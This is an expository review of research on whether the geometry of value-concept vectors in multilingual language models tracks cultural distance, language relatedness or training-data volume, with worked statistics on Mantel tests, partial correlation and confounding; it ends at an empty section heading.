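# Does the geometry of value representations in language models track culture, language relatedness or training data volume?

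## The question and the three yardsticks

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Most widely used models are multilingual, meaning that one network with one set of parameters handles many languages, such as English, Tamil and Swahili. The network computes long lists of numbers as it processes a sentence, and researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to abstract concepts, including moral ones such as fairness, harm or truthfulness. The pattern for such a *value concept* differs between languages, and these differences might track one of three main factors. The first is culture, in which case languages whose speakers hold similar values would have similar patterns. The second is how closely the languages are related, by common descent and grammar. The third is how much text in each language the developers had to train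 on.

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies fairness using pairs of short English texts from StereoSet, a dataset of social stereotypes. In one pair about a mother at home, the text that counts as fair has her doing yardwork outside, and the text that counts as stereotyped has her cooking in the kitchen. The researchers used Google Translate to put such pairs into 15 other languages, including Swahili and Tamil, and fed them to several models. One of these was BLOOMZ, an open model family whose training text includes English, Swahili and Tamil.

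### Directions and distances

The 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model processes text through 30 layers. At each layer, it computes a list of 4,096 numbers, called an *activation*, for each position in the text. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, these 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where angles and lengths work by the same rules. Subtracting each stereotyped text's activations from those of its fair counterpart, then averaging the differences, gives a *concept vector*, an arrow in that space that points from stereotyped towards fair. Each language, such as English, Tamil or Swahili, has its own concept vector.

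To compare two arrows *u* and *v*, most studies take their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows, so only direction counts. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24/25, or 0.96, because the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, because the arrows are at a right angle. For arrows pointing in opposite directions it is −1. *Cross-lingual consistency* is the cosine similarity between two languages' vectors for the same concept.

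So if the Tamil and Swahili vectors for fairness are close, the model's activations shift in nearly the same way in both languages when a stereotype is removed from a text. It does not mean that Tamil and Swahili speakers agree about what is fair, or that the model would judge a given case the same way in both languages. The texts are translations of English-language stereotypes, so the vectors can reflect distinctly Tamil or Swahili ideas of fairness only through what the model has learned to associate with the translated words.

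Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives a distance, and a table of the distances between all pairs of languages is a *distance matrix*. BLOOMZ's training text covers 12 of the 16 languages in the study, which makes 66 pairs. Surveys, family trees and text counts can each provide another matrix for the same pairs. The question is whether the pairs that are close together or far apart in the model's matrix are also close together or far apart in the others.

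### Culture: what people answer in surveys

The usual source for *cultural distance* is the World Values Survey (WVS), which an international network of researchers has run in waves since 1981. Interviewers give a questionnaire to a sample of each country's general population in the local languages. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) lists survey items including trust in people of another religion, whether freedom matters more than equality, and how often the respondent attends religious services. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers 66 countries or territories.

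Answers can be converted into distances between countries in more than one way. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, kept questions with a clear for and against, and computed the weighted share of each population in favour. Each country is represented by a list of these shares, and two countries are close if their lists are similar. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, also rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them within categories such as migration, security and religious values. Averaging reduces noise but can hide real disagreement. For example, two countries may get the same score for ethical values while differing on every question in the category.

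Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, and Christian Welzel reduced the survey much further, to two dimensions. They applied factor analysis, a method that finds a few underlying scales behind answers that tend to vary together, to ten indicators. The first scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, attitudes to abortion and what children should learn. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on trust in other people, happiness, willingness to sign petitions, tolerance of homosexuality, and whether people put economic and physical security first. Each country becomes a point on a map, and the cultural distance between two countries is the distance between their points.

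Geert Hofstede's dimensions come from management research. His first survey covered 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries. The present version scores a country on six scales:

- power distance, or how far people accept unequal power
- individualism
- masculinity, Hofstede's name for putting competition above care
- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term orientation
- indulgence

A fixed formula computes each score from four survey questions. Arora and colleagues note that critics object to the scheme because it equates cultures with countries and may be out of date. The staff of one company are also an odd sample to represent a nation, and the WVS looks like the better yardstick for most purposes. But neither survey covers toxicity or harmful instructions, two of the value concepts researchers look for in models. Cultural distance therefore measures in general how far two populations differ, and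 it may be a poor guide to any single concept.

### Relatedness and structure: family trees and grammar

*Genealogical distance* is based on the family tree of languages. English and German are West Germanic, Swedish is North Germanic, French is Romance, and all four are Indo-European. In *URIEL and lang2vec*, Littell, Mortensen and colleagues (2017) encoded the tree as numbers in a database, URIEL, which the lang2vec tool reads. Each family and branch is a column, and a language gets a 1 in each column it belongs to and a 0 elsewhere. Using only the columns for Indo-European, Germanic, West Germanic, North Germanic and Romance, the cosine similarity is 1 for English and German, 0.67 for English and Swedish, and 0.41 for English and French.

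This is crude. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Matching Matters*, object that it flattens the tree: a recent shared branch, such as Germanic for German and English, counts for no more than a remote one, such as Indo-European for German and Hindi. They instead place the tree in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with room for ever more branches further out. Another option is to estimate the whole tree statistically. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* uses 100 versions of a tree of 6,635 languages because nobody knows the true tree.

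*Typological distance* compares the structure of languages, regardless of ancestry. URIEL's grammar columns record facts such as whether the subject comes before the verb, and other columns cover the sound system. English and Kazakh both put the subject first, but English has prepositions where Kazakh has postpositions. Much of the data is missing. Averaged over its sources, the 2017 version had values for only 34% of the grammar entries in the languages for which it had any. The tool can fill the gaps from the ten nearest languages, measuring nearness by descent, location and known features together. Littell and colleagues put the accuracy of these guesses at about 93%, but a guess taken from a sister language makes the two look alike because they are related. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) repeats an earlier warning about this family bias.

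Errors in typological distance can be large. Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) point out in *URIEL+* that URIEL put Croatian and Serbian, which are close to mutually intelligible, at a distance of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their revised database gives 0.00. It also gives no distance when no feature is recorded for both languages, unless the user asks it to fill the gaps.

One of the sources they added is Grambank, for which Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023) coded 195 grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties from 215 families. It is the best current basis for measuring grammatical distance, though it leaves out sound systems. In *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, they estimated that, on average, descent accounted for 0.72 of the variation in grammatical features and location for 0.03. They caution that the two are hard to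 separate, since languages split as their speakers move apart. Still, because descent accounts for so much of the variation, it makes sense to treat genealogical and typological distance as two ways to test one hypothesis.

### Data volume: shares and proxies

The most direct measure of *data volume* is each language's share of a model's pretraining text, where the developers publish it. Xu and colleagues list these shares for two model families. BLOOMZ's text is 30% English, about 0.5% Tamil and about 0.015% Swahili. LLaMA2's is 89.7% English, and its listed languages include neither Tamil nor Swahili.

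For most newer models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the training data is in each language, so researchers count text in public sources instead. Arora and colleagues list the number of Wikipedia articles in each language they study, from 43,145 in Tagalog to 2.7 million in German. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) sorts 30 languages into five tiers by their number of characters in MADLAD-400, a public corpus drawn from web crawls. English, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch each have over 200 billion characters. Swahili, with 2.4 billion, is in the middle tier, and Wolof is in the lowest, which is under 100 million. Languages with a lot of text are called *high-resource*, and those with little are called *low-resource*.

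Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) built the *MADLAD-400* corpus by running a language detector over all snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive up to August 2022. They then looked at samples from each of 498 languages and dropped 79 of those languages. They found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498. This matters for a study of values because a low-resource language may have a corpus that is both smaller and more religious, and a character count measures only its size.

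Culture and descent give a distance between two languages directly, but data volume is measured for each language separately, so researchers have to choose how to combine two volumes into one number for the pair. Subtracting shares of BLOOMZ's training data puts Tamil and Swahili close together, half a percentage point apart, with English about 30 points from both. With ratios, Tamil and Swahili are also far apart, since English has about 60 times as much text as Tamil, and Tamil has about 33 times as much as Swahili. A third option is to use the smaller of the two volumes, on the idea that the language the model has learned less well limits how closely the vectors can match.

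### Surveys describe countries, prompts come in languages

The WVS separates Mexico from Argentina, but a Spanish prompt doesn't tell a model which country is meant unless it includes that information. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) lists seventh-wave questionnaires in Spanish for Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and others, and in Arabic for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya and Morocco. The problem is worse for English because it is a second language in so many places. The same paper lists Kenya's questionnaire language as Swahili, while *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses Kenya as one of three countries for English, along with Great Britain and the United States.

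One way to avoid this problem is to study only languages spoken mainly in one country. Arora and colleagues did so with 13 languages, and *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) gives the same reason for preferring languages such as Indonesian, Burmese and Shona to Spanish. This approach excludes the languages with the most speakers and the most text.

The other repair keeps them and weights each country by its native speakers. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, did this for 16 languages. If country *k* has the survey score $x_k$ and $n_{\ell k}$ native speakers of language $\ell$, the language's score is

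$$c_\ell=\frac{\sum_k n_{\ell k}\,x_k}{\sum_k n_{\ell k}}$$

A language with 30 million native speakers in a country that scores 0.2, and 10 million in one that scores 0.6, would get 0.3.

The formula is reasonable, but it has problems. The values assigned to English are mostly American, and Kenya contributes almost nothing to them, however much English Kenyans write online. Spanish gets a blend of values that may not match any actual country. Each country's average also covers everyone in it, so Tamil and Hindi both get India's figure and look culturally almost identical by construction. India's questionnaires were in Bengali, English, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu, but not Tamil. The formula also reduces 66 countries to 16 languages, which leaves few data points for computing a correlation.

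### What each hypothesis predicts

The three languages of the opening case show how differently the yardsticks can place the same pairs.

| | English | Tamil | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey countries | United States, Great Britain, Kenya and others | India | Kenya |
| Language family | Indo-European | Dravidian | Niger-Congo |
| Share of BLOOMZ training text | 30% | 0.5% | 0.015% |

If *culture* drives the geometry, cross-lingual consistency should fall as cultural distance grows, regardless of how closely the languages are related. Finnish and Swedish belong to different language families, but they should have similar vectors because Finns and Swedes give similar survey answers. The pattern should also depend on the concept. If two populations disagree about gender roles but not about lying, the vectors for their languages should show a gap for fairness and little or none for truthfulness.

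If *relatedness* drives the geometry, Finnish should instead lie nearer to Hungarian, which is also a Uralic language, and Tamil should lie nearer to Telugu, which is also Dravidian, than to Hindi, which is also spoken in India. English, Tamil and Swahili come from three separate families, so relatedness gives no reason to expect any two of them to be close. Related languages share words and sentence patterns, which would let a model reuse for one language what it learned from another. This mechanism isn't specific to morality, so a concept with no moral content should show much the same pattern.

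If *data volume* drives the geometry, high-resource languages should resemble one another and low-resource ones should differ from them. Whether two low-resource languages should be close to each other is less clear, and depends on which of the pair measures above one accepts. Unlike the other two hypotheses, this one predicts that the geometry should change between LLaMA2, whose training data is 90% English, and BLOOMZ, because the models have different training mixes but the cultures and language families are the same.

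The three yardsticks overlap, so a raw correlation with one of them is weak evidence that the geometry tracks that one and not another. Studies can add partial correlation, which removes what a third measure already predicts, and permutation tests, which shuffle the labels to estimate the correlation expected by chance.

Two other factors could produce or hide any of these patterns. One is *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and show intended values, largely in English. Rystrøm and colleagues treat post-training and pretraining data as competing sources of a model's cultural values. A model prompted in Danish should lean towards Danish values if the pretraining data matter most, and towards American values if English post-training matters most. Post-training might also move the concept vectors of other languages towards the English one.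 Comparing the same model before and after post-training would show whether this happens.

The other rival explanation is *geography*. Neighbouring peoples trade, borrow words and often share a religion, so geographic closeness can be mistaken for cultural or linguistic similarity. The geographic distance between languages is also hard to measure. URIEL gives each language a single point, with English near London and Spanish near Madrid, even though most speakers of both live elsewhere. Ng and colleagues replace the point with the distribution of speakers across countries, and define the distance between two languages as the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other.

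## How to test explanations that overlap

Swedish and Danish are both North Germanic languages with plenty of text online, and Swedes and Danes give similar answers in surveys. If a model's fairness vectors for the two languages nearly coincide, culture, language relatedness and training data volume would each explain the result equally well. Many pairs of languages are similar in all three ways to some degree, so telling the explanations apart takes suitable statistics and a careful choice of languages.

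### Why the yardsticks overlap

Countries with many Nobel prizes also tend to have many IKEA stores, because both cluster in northern Europe. Bromham and Yaxley (2023) use this example in *Neighbours and relatives* to show how geography produces correlations between things that have no direct causal link. They add that neighbours often share ancestry too, which makes it hard to separate its effects from those of proximity.

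In *Ancestry, Language and Culture*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015) measured some of this overlap. They used the genetic distance between populations as a rough guide to how long ago the populations had common ancestors. Across pairs of countries, genetic distance correlated at 0.22 with the distance between their languages on the family tree, 0.18 with the distance between their religions, and 0.27 with the distance between their answers to 98 WVS questions. The link with language was stronger when they left out the Americas and Oceania, where colonisation and the slave trade had replaced many people's ancestral languages. These correlations are low enough that it should be possible to separate the effects of the different distances.

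*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much of the variation between countries follows the family tree of the languages spoken there. The share was roughly half for the WVS scale from traditional to secular values and roughly 80% for the scale from survival to self-expression values. So a cultural distance computed from these two scales already reflects a good deal of linguistic relatedness.

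Wealth is related to both culture and data volume. The survival scale depends partly on whether people put economic security first, so rich and poor countries tend to score differently on it. Richer economies also produce more web text, as Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Equality has a Price*, which compares 30 mostly European languages. The amount of crawled text in those languages varies by four orders of magnitude. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports that countries with a larger share of economic output generally appear more often in five collections of captioned images.

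### Comparing two distance matrices

Sixteen languages make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. To compare a model with a survey, researchers write the 120 model distances in one column and the 120 cultural distances in another, in the same order, and compute the correlation between the columns. If $m_{ij}$ is the model distance between languages *i* and *j*, $c_{ij}$ is their cultural distance, and bars mark averages, the correlation is

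$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(m_{ij}-\bar m)(c_{ij}-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(m_{ij}-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(c_{ij}-\bar c)^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two columns after subtracting each column's average. It runs from −1 to 1.

It is harder to decide whether a given *r* could be due to chance, because the 120 pairs are far from independent. Each language appears in 15 of them, so bad Finnish translations would make 15 distances wrong together. To pass the usual 5% significance threshold, a correlation would have to reach 0.18 with 120 independent observations, but 0.50 with 16, the number of languages.

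The usual solution is the *Mantel test*, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. It is a permutation test with these steps:

1. Compute the correlation between the two matrices.
2. Shuffle the language labels of one matrix, moving whole rows and columns. If Finnish changes places with Tamil, the cell for Finnish and Swedish now holds the distance between Tamil and Swedish.
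3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

Shuffling the language labels instead of the 120 separate distances keeps each language's 15 distances together, so the test accounts for pairs that share a language. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 labels, so researchers draw a random sample of them.

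With very few items, a permutation test can't reach significance however clear the pattern is. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether six moral concepts in a model fall into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. Only ten such splits exist, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10.

### Removing what a third measure predicts

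Suppose a study finds the following correlations between its matrices. The numbers are invented.

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model distance and cultural distance | 0.45 |
| Model distance and typological distance | 0.60 |
| Cultural distance and typological distance | 0.50 |

Culture seems to matter, but some of the 0.45 must come from its overlap with typology. A *partial correlation* removes that part. First, fit a straight line that predicts the model distances from the typological distances, and keep the errors. Do the same for the cultural distances. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of errors. The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it:

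$$r_{mc\cdot t}=\frac{r_{mc}-r_{mt}\,r_{ct}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mt}^2)(1-r_{ct}^2)}}$$

Here *m* stands for the model, *c* for culture and *t* for typology. The result for culture is

$$\frac{0.45-0.60\times0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.25)}}=\frac{0.15}{0.693}\approx0.22$$

Swapping *c* and *t* in the formula gives a correlation of about 0.48 for typology with culture removed. Removing culture therefore reduces typology's correlation by only a fifth, while removing typology halves culture's.

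*Regression on distance matrices* does the same job for any number of measures. It predicts each model distance from all the other distances at once:

$$m_{ij}=b_0+b_1c_{ij}+b_2t_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Researchers can add further terms, such as geographic distance. They again test significance by shuffling labels. In the invented study, the weights are 0.20 for culture and 0.50 for typology, with all distances rescaled to the same spread.

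Typology and culture together account for 39% of the variation in model distances. Typology alone accounts for 36% and culture alone for 20%, so culture adds 3 points to typology, and typology adds 19 to culture. The remaining 17 points could belong to either, and no formula can divide them, because they come from pairs of languages that are close on both measures or far apart on both. A study that reports only partial correlations leaves out these shared points, which can make both explanations look weaker than they are.

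Measurement error is a more practical worry. Suppose the typological distances have a correlation of only 0.8 with how much the languages really differ in structure, because the database has random gaps and mistakes. Dividing typology's correlations by 0.8 corrects for this error and raises them to 0.75 with the model and about 0.63 with culture. The partial correlation for culture then falls from 0.22 to about −0.04, so typology that the database failed to record could account for the whole 0.22. Such errors are a realistic concern, since URIEL once put Croatian and Serbian at a distance of 0.90. Errors in the cultural distances, by contrast, make culture look less important than it is.

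### Galton's problem

In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton objected to a study that compared customs across many societies. Some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Languages have the same problem, known as *Galton's problem*. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all inherited their grammar from Latin, and their speakers share a Catholic history, so they don't count as three separate confirmations of a link between grammar and values. Borrowing causes the problem as well as descent. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* explains that two unrelated traits are more likely to be correlated if both have spread from neighbour to neighbour.

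The Mantel test accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a language, but it treats the languages themselves as interchangeable. Guillot and Rousset (2011) measured the effect of this assumption in *Dismantling the Mantel tests* by simulating pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. A sound test at the 5% level should find a connection in 5% of such cases. The Mantel test did so in 25% to 40% of cases with 50 sites and strong smoothness, and in as many as 55% with 200 sites. When they paired the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon with a simulated disease rate that was as smooth as a real one, the false positive rate was 27.5%.

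The problem is that shuffling also removes the resemblance between related languages. Giving Tamil's value to Spanish breaks any connection between the two matrices, as intended, but it also makes Spanish less like Italian. The shuffles therefore measure how large a correlation can arise by chance when one variable has no family structure, and chance correlations can be much larger when both variables have it.

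Researchers often use a *partial Mantel test* to fix this. It computes the partial correlation given a third matrix, such as geographic or genealogical distance, and then shuffles as before. Raufaste and Rousset gave an example where its p-values were misleading in *Are Partial Mantel Tests Adequate?* (2001). Guillot and Rousset later found that it did little better than the simple test in simulations. Fitting a straight line to the distances removes only a small part of the structure, so neighbours still have similar errors. Guillot and Rousset warn that the same happens when both variables follow a family tree.

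Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023) partly defend the Mantel test in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*. They found no excess of false positives when only one of the two variables had spatial structure. When both did, the false positive rate rose to about 40% for the simple test and 30% for the partial test, and it reached about 55% for regression with several structured matrices. They suggest a stricter significance threshold in such cases, such as 0.05/6 (about 0.008) for the partial test.

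The defence of the partial Mantel test doesn't help much here, because the test fails when both survey values and the model's geometry follow the language tree. Survey values do, as Claessens and colleagues showed, and the geometry probably does too if related languages share words and grammar. A partial Mantel p-value of 0.03 for culture is therefore weak evidence, while one of 0.001 deserves some attention.

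Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated national variables that both closely followed the language tree. An ordinary regression found a false connection in 36% of cases. Adding a separate baseline for each language family only reduced this to 32%, because languages within a family are still related to different degrees. False positives disappeared when they built into the regression the assumption that countries with closely related languages have similar values. After corrections of this kind, half of the 12 published cross-country correlations they reanalysed were compatible with zero. Their method works on values for single countries, so it would need to be adapted for distances between pairs of countries.

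Another option is to restrict the shuffling, as *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure* (2019) does for geography. For languages, this would mean shuffling only within families, so Spanish could be exchanged with Italian but never with Tamil. Small samples may allow too few such shuffles. Amayuelas and colleagues chose their 16 languages from nine families so that Indo-European would not dominate, which helps avoid duplicates. But if no family has more than two languages, such a sample allows only 128 different shuffles.

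### How pooling can hide a relation

A correlation over all pairs can also miss a relation that is really there. Here are six invented pairs of languages, each with a score for relatedness followed by one for cross-lingual consistency:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich pairs | 0.2, 0.55 | 0.4, 0.70 | 0.6, 0.85 |
| Data-poor pairs | 0.6, 0.35 | 0.8, 0.50 | 1.0, 0.65 |

In each row, consistency rises by 0.15 whenever relatedness rises by 0.2, so the correlation is 1. Over all six pairs, the correlation is exactly 0. The data-poor pairs are more closely related on average than the other pairs (0.8 versus 0.4) but less consistent (0.50 versus 0.70). This difference between the groups cancels the positive correlation within them.

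Controlling for data volume with a partial correlation would recover the correlation of 1 in this example, because the slope is the same in both groups. It would work less well if relatedness mattered only for data-rich languages, perhaps because the model had learned the others too poorly to reuse anything between them. The partial correlation would then average a strong relation in the data-rich group with no relation in the other. Computing the correlation separately for each group, as Xu and colleagues do for their concept vectors, would show the difference.

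In real samples, pooling may be more likely to create a spurious relation than to hide a real one. For example, the five languages with the most text in Meyer and Buys's list are all Indo-European. If data-rich languages have consistent vectors simply because the model has learned them well, some of that consistency will look like an effect of relatedness in a pooled correlation.

Splitting the sample by data volume leaves much less evidence in each group. Dividing sixteen languages into eight data-rich and eight data-poor ones gives only 28 pairs within each group. The other 64 pairs combine a data-rich language with a data-poor one, such as English and Swahili, and how to classify them depends on how data volume is defined for a pair.

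### Data volume belongs to one language

There are at least three ways to turn two volumes into one number, and each tests a different idea:

- The *minimum* makes the less-known language a bottleneck, so adding more English text would do nothing for the match between English and Swahili.
- The *sum* assumes that more text on either side helps.
- The *difference* assumes that languages with similar amounts of text end up alike, whether the amounts are large or small.

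The choice matters even for three languages. The table below uses each language's share of BLOOMZ's training text. The sum and the difference use base-10 logarithms of these shares, so that a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%.

| | Minimum | Sum of logs | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Tamil | 0.5% | 1.18 | 1.78 |
| English–Swahili | 0.015% | −0.35 | 3.30 |
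| Tamil–Swahili | 0.015% | −2.12 | 1.52 |

If consistency depends on the sum of the two languages' training data volumes, Tamil and Swahili should have the least consistent vectors of the three pairs. If it depends on the difference, they should have the most consistent. If it depends on the minimum, they should match as badly as English and Swahili do. A study that reports no effect of data volume after testing only the difference has not ruled out the sum or the minimum, and the minimum seems the most plausible of the three.

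The difference also has a statistical weakness. Quilodrán and colleagues distinguish variables that describe a single object from variables that exist only between two objects. They simulated 25 objects with two properties correlated at 0.5, then converted both into distances. The average correlation between the distances was only 0.14, and the Mantel test detected it less than half the time. When the original correlation was −0.5, the distances again gave about +0.14, so the conversion had lost the direction of the effect.

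To test whether a property of individual objects explains the distances between them, they recommend *distance-based redundancy analysis*. It assigns each language a position so that the distances between positions match the distance matrix, then measures how much of the spread in positions the property predicts. A simpler check would be to average each language's consistency with the 15 others and correlate that average with its data volume. This leaves only 16 observations, but the small sample size is easy to see.

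Public text counts are only proxies for training data volume. In Hakimov and colleagues' tests of dialogue games, the amount of crawled text correlated at 0.72 with the scores of open-weight models. The correlations for the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 0.03 and 0.06. The higher correlation for open-weight models is reassuring for studies of concept vectors, since outside researchers need an open model to read its activations.

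### Pairs that pull the yardsticks apart

The most informative pairs are close on one yardstick and far apart on another. Finnish is close to Swedish in its speakers' survey answers but to Hungarian by descent, and all three languages have plenty of text. A study could therefore calculate

$$D=\cos(v_{\text{Finnish}},v_{\text{Swedish}})-\cos(v_{\text{Finnish}},v_{\text{Hungarian}})$$

where each *v* is the concept vector for fairness in that language. Culture predicts that *D* is positive, relatedness that it is negative, and data volume that it is near zero.

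Contact between Finnish and Swedish could also produce a positive *D*, even without shared values. Finland was part of Sweden for centuries, Swedish is still an official language there, and Finnish has many Swedish loanwords. Repeating the calculation for a concept with no moral content, such as temperature (hot versus cold), would help test this. If *D* is just as large for temperature as for fairness, shared values aren't the reason.

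Hungarian is a second case. Spolaore and Wacziarg point out that the Magyar conquest gave Hungary a Uralic language but left few genetic traces, so Hungarians are genetically close to their Slavic neighbours, such as the Poles. Hungarian vectors should be closer to Finnish ones if the geometry tracks language relatedness, and closer to Polish ones if it tracks culture or contact.

Croatian and Serbian are so similar in grammar and descent that these can hardly explain a gap between their value representations, but Croatia is mostly Catholic and Serbia mostly Orthodox. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, so a fair comparison should use the Latin one for both languages, as Hakimov and colleagues did. A remaining gap could come from values, data volume or noise. The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, since the model might treat the two as one language.

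Each of these comparisons is a single case, and a researcher who looks through enough languages will find some that support any hypothesis. The comparisons are stronger evidence if the researcher specifies the language pairs and predictions before computing the vectors.

### One direction or a pattern of directions

So far, "geometry" has meant how one concept's direction compares across languages, such as fairness in Tamil and fairness in Swahili. It can also mean the pattern of relations among several concepts within each language. To compare these patterns, researchers measure how close fairness is to harm, loyalty and truthfulness in Tamil and then in Swahili.

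Cross-lingual consistency can be zero even when the pattern of similarities between values is identical in both languages. For example, in a two-dimensional space, one language might have the vector (1, 0) for fairness and (0.6, 0.8) for loyalty, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. In another language, both vectors might be rotated by 90 degrees, so that fairness is (0, 1) and loyalty is (−0.8, 0.6). Each vector then has a cosine similarity of 0 with its counterpart in the first language, but the similarity between fairness and loyalty is still 0.6.

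The pattern seems closer to what people usually mean by a cultural difference in values, since two societies might both recognise fairness and loyalty but differ in how closely they connect them. A low consistency score could just mean that the model stores two languages in different directions. But consistency matters more for anyone who wants to find a fairness vector in English and use it to change a model's behaviour in Tamil.

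Reblitz-Richardson studied the pattern in small open models, without comparing languages. For each of six moral concepts, including care, loyalty and sanctity, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to separate sentences about the concept from matched neutral sentences. Each classifier gave one direction, and the average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.26. Six concepts give only 15 pairwise similarities, so a comparison of two languages would rest on 15 numbers for each. Comparing every pair of languages this way would produce another distance matrix, which researchers could compare with culture, typology and data volume as before.

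### When the space is used unevenly

A cosine similarity of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson built a matching set of non-moral concepts in the same way and got an average of 0.013, so 0.26 looks substantial by comparison. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about 0.016 of zero, provided the model uses all dimensions equally.

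Often, all of a model's activations share a large common part, which raises their cosine similarity. Suppose two activations have a common part of length 3, and each also has an individual part of length 1 at a right angle to the common part and to the other's individual part. Their cosine similarity is 9/10, even though their individual parts have nothing in common. Concept vectors mostly avoid this problem because subtracting a stereotyped text's activations from those of its fair counterpart removes the common part.

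Concept vectors computed from differences between texts can be similar even when the concepts are unrelated. If a few dimensions vary much more than the rest, they dominate these differences, and the vectors mainly reflect those dimensions. When nearly all the variation lies in 16 directions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.25, positive or negative, instead of the 0.016 expected if the variation were spread evenly across about 4,000 dimensions. Researchers can rescale the dimensions to have equal spread, or compare the vector for fairness in Tamil with the one for truthfulness in Swahili to see how much similarity arises without a shared concept.

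The inflation would affect a Mantel test only if it differed between pairs of languages, since adding a constant to every distance leaves the correlation unchanged. It may differ with data volume. A model that has seen little Swahili or Wolof might squeeze both into a narrow part of the space, which would make their concept vectors similar for reasons unrelated to values. Noise makes vectors look less similar. If the vectors from two halves of the Swahili texts have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, a low similarity between Swahili and Tamil is weak evidence of how the model represents fairness in either language.

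## Word meanings in text from many languages

A language model learns about Finland and Hungary only from text. If Finns and Hungarians wrote about fairness and shame in exactly the same way, a model trained on their writing could not pick up a difference in their values, even if surveys showed a large one. Any model's geometry can therefore track culture and ancestry only to the extent that ordinary text reflects them.

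Researchers measure word meanings with *word embeddings*, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which each word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "dog" and "cat", get similar lists. To compare two languages, researchers check whether words with similar lists in one language have translations with similar lists in the other. Geometry here means the pattern of these similarities within each language.

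### Shared customs and word neighbours

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages from ten families, using embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. The nearest English neighbours of "beautiful" are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations are much less similar to "beau", at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. To measure a word's *alignment* between two languages, the researchers took its 100 nearest neighbours in one language and correlated their similarities to the word with the similarities between their translations and the word's translation. They then did the same in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations.

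Words for numbers, time and kinship aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37 and "feather" only 0.12. For comparison, two sets of English embeddings trained on different texts averaged 0.53. Alignment correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, so it captures meaning only roughly.

Cultural similarity was the share of 92 traits in the Ethnographic Atlas that two societies have in common. The atlas records practices such as how a society gets its food, its marriage rules and its rituals. Cultural similarity predicted alignment with a coefficient of 0.20, compared with −0.20 for geographic distance and −0.18 for distance on the language family tree, which could be measured only for Indo-European languages. With geography and ancestry controlled, culture still had a coefficient of 0.25, though this estimate can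 only draw on Indo-European languages. Culture, ancestry and geography together accounted for 36% of the variation in alignment.

This is good evidence that text reflects culture, but culture here means farming, marriage and settlement, not opinions about abortion or trust. The link was strongest for words about food and drink (r = 0.29). It was among the weakest, and not significant, for words about emotion and cognition, which seem closer to values. Some of the overall link may also come from relatedness between languages. Thompson and colleagues gave each language family and region its own baseline, but family baselines hardly reduced false positives in simulations by Claessens and colleagues.

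### Emotion words

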